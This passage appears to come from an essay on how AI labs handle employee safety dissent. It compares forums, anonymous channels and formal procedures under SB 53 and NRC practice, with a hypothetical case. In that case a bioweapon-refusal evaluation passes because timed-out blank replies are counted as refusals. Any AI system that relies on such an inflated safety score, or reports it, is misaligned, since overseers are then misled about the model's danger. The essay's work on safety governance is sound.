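| Protection from retaliation | Company rules, and labour law if the post is about working conditions | Company policy, and the law for some reports | Agency rules and whistleblower law |
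| Exposure to leaks | High | Low | Low unless the agency publishes the case |
| Ability to pool evidence | High | Low, unless reviewers ask around | Limited mostly to the reviewers |

Protection from retaliation is hard to compare. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal routes are riskier, because most people probably report internally first. If 95% of whistleblowers did so and made up 90% of the retaliation cases, each would run about half the risk of someone who went outside. AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious is sensible either way.

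Microsoft's new reporting route has the same weakness as OpenAI's in the last row.

### A flawed safety test a week before launch

In another invented example, Ines has moved to a large AI lab in California. A week before the lab releases a new model, she looks at a test of whether the model refuses to help make biological weapons. The model had to refuse at least 97% of 400 dangerous requests to pass, and it appeared to refuse 392, or 98%. But Ines finds that 120 of those 392 replies were blank because the test server had timed out, and the software had counted them as refusals.

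The model actually refused only 272 requests. Depending on how it would have answered the other 120, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from 68% to 98%. Ines has discovered that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Repeating the 120 requests would take two working days, so the lab can still launch on time if someone orders the repeat by Wednesday evening.

Suppose she posts her finding in an open Slack channel. She leaves out the requests because the lab lets only 15 people see them. An engineer on another team soon adds that the time-outs happen only on the test server, so customers would have received full answers. By Tuesday, 60 people have reacted to the post. Most assume that someone has told the head of safety, another example of the bystander effect, but she is travelling and has not seen the post. Nobody in the thread can order a new test or is responsible for finding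 someone who can, and by Thursday it is too late.

Telling her manager could be Ines's quickest route, because he could order the new test that afternoon. But he has promised his own boss that the launch will be on time, earlier models passed the same test, and he has not heard about the time-outs from the other engineer. He decides to look into it after the release. As with the printout that Rocha gave his supervisor, one person decides whether the concern goes any further. Ines could go over her manager's head, but he might find out. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* reports that NRC employees who had done so under the agency's open-door policy told a focus group that their supervisors heard about it and promptly confronted them.

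If Ines sends an anonymous report on Monday evening, the compliance team reads it on Tuesday and passes it to an expert, who asks for the server logs. Ines sees the request when she next checks the portal, late on Wednesday. The first monthly update under SB 53 might arrive three weeks after the launch. Anonymity also gives her little protection, because only three people have opened those logs.

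Her legal position is uncertain too. SB 53 lets her use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a specific and substantial danger. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, and an invalid test is not evidence of danger. If the lab published the 98% figure, she might be safer reporting a breach of the law, since SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but by then the model would probably be public.

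Under a procedure like the NRC's, Ines could formally object to the launch report, and the executive responsible would normally have to wait for an evaluation before signing it. At the NRC's new target of 11 to 15 business days, this would postpone the launch by one to two weeks for the sake of a two-day test, so the executive would be tempted to find a compelling reason to sign before the evaluation was finished. Ines could object this way only if she had helped write or review the report. If she worked on another team, she would have to wait until the lab had adopted the report and then challenge it.

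In this case a fast answer matters more than a thorough review. Before each launch, the lab could put someone on duty with the power to order a new safety test. That person would have to answer any objection to a test within one working day, in the thread where the employee raised it. If nobody answered in time, the launch would pause. Amazon and Meta have a similar arrangement for serious technical incidents.

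### Whether formal routes support debate or close it

A forum and a formal route can make up for some of each other's weaknesses when used together. Ines could learn about the time-outs in the open thread and include them in a formal report. The reviewers would then receive a stronger case, which her colleagues had already checked for flaws. The reviewers could post their answer in the same thread for the next person who finds blank replies.

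According to Harrison, staff survey results at the US Food and Drug Administration improved when the agency made differing opinions much more visible. Harrison recommended that the NRC also be more open about the outcomes of its cases. Anthropic's forum for sharing concerns and its anonymous channel could work together in the same way, though the company has not published any results.

Managers can also use a formal route to move an argument out of view. The NRC created its differing professional opinion procedure in about 1976, apparently because some staff were raising technical concerns in public, according to a history compiled by the NRC. That motive may have been harmless, since people who get a good answer inside an organisation have less reason to go to a newspaper. However, a manager who dislikes a thread can tell its author to file a report instead, and the discussion then ends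 whether or not the report leads to anything. At Google DeepMind, the senior staff who were meant to evaluate Alex Turner's proposal on military contracts never evaluated it.

A completed review can make a debate harder to reopen. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable up to a point, since a company that reopened every decision would struggle to release anything. But AIWI found no way to appeal in the policy, and colleagues may believe that the review settled a technical question when the reviewers checked only who made the decision and what information they had. OpenAI also lists unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as possible misconduct, so employees who moved the argument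 to a private messaging group could be accused of misconduct.

Harrison found wide agreement at the NRC that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to express a differing view and get a response. A dissenter could take this as respect, or as a hint that her objection is unlikely to change anything. Since March the agency has also declined to revisit issues it has already addressed. This saves work when someone files the same complaint twice, but it makes the first review matter more.

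Hilton and colleagues accepted in their letter that employees should try an adequate anonymous process before making confidential information public. A company could exploit this concession by setting up a process and calling it adequate. But their definition requires the process to reach regulators and an independent expert organisation as well as the board, so an internal line run by a compliance team does not meet it by itself.

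A lab could reduce the conflict with a rule that anyone may still discuss the parts that are not secret after a report is filed. In Ines's case, the thread about blank replies would stay open while the reviewers examined the dangerous requests in private. If moderators locked the thread as soon as she filed, her colleagues would have good reason to think the lab wanted to end the discussion.
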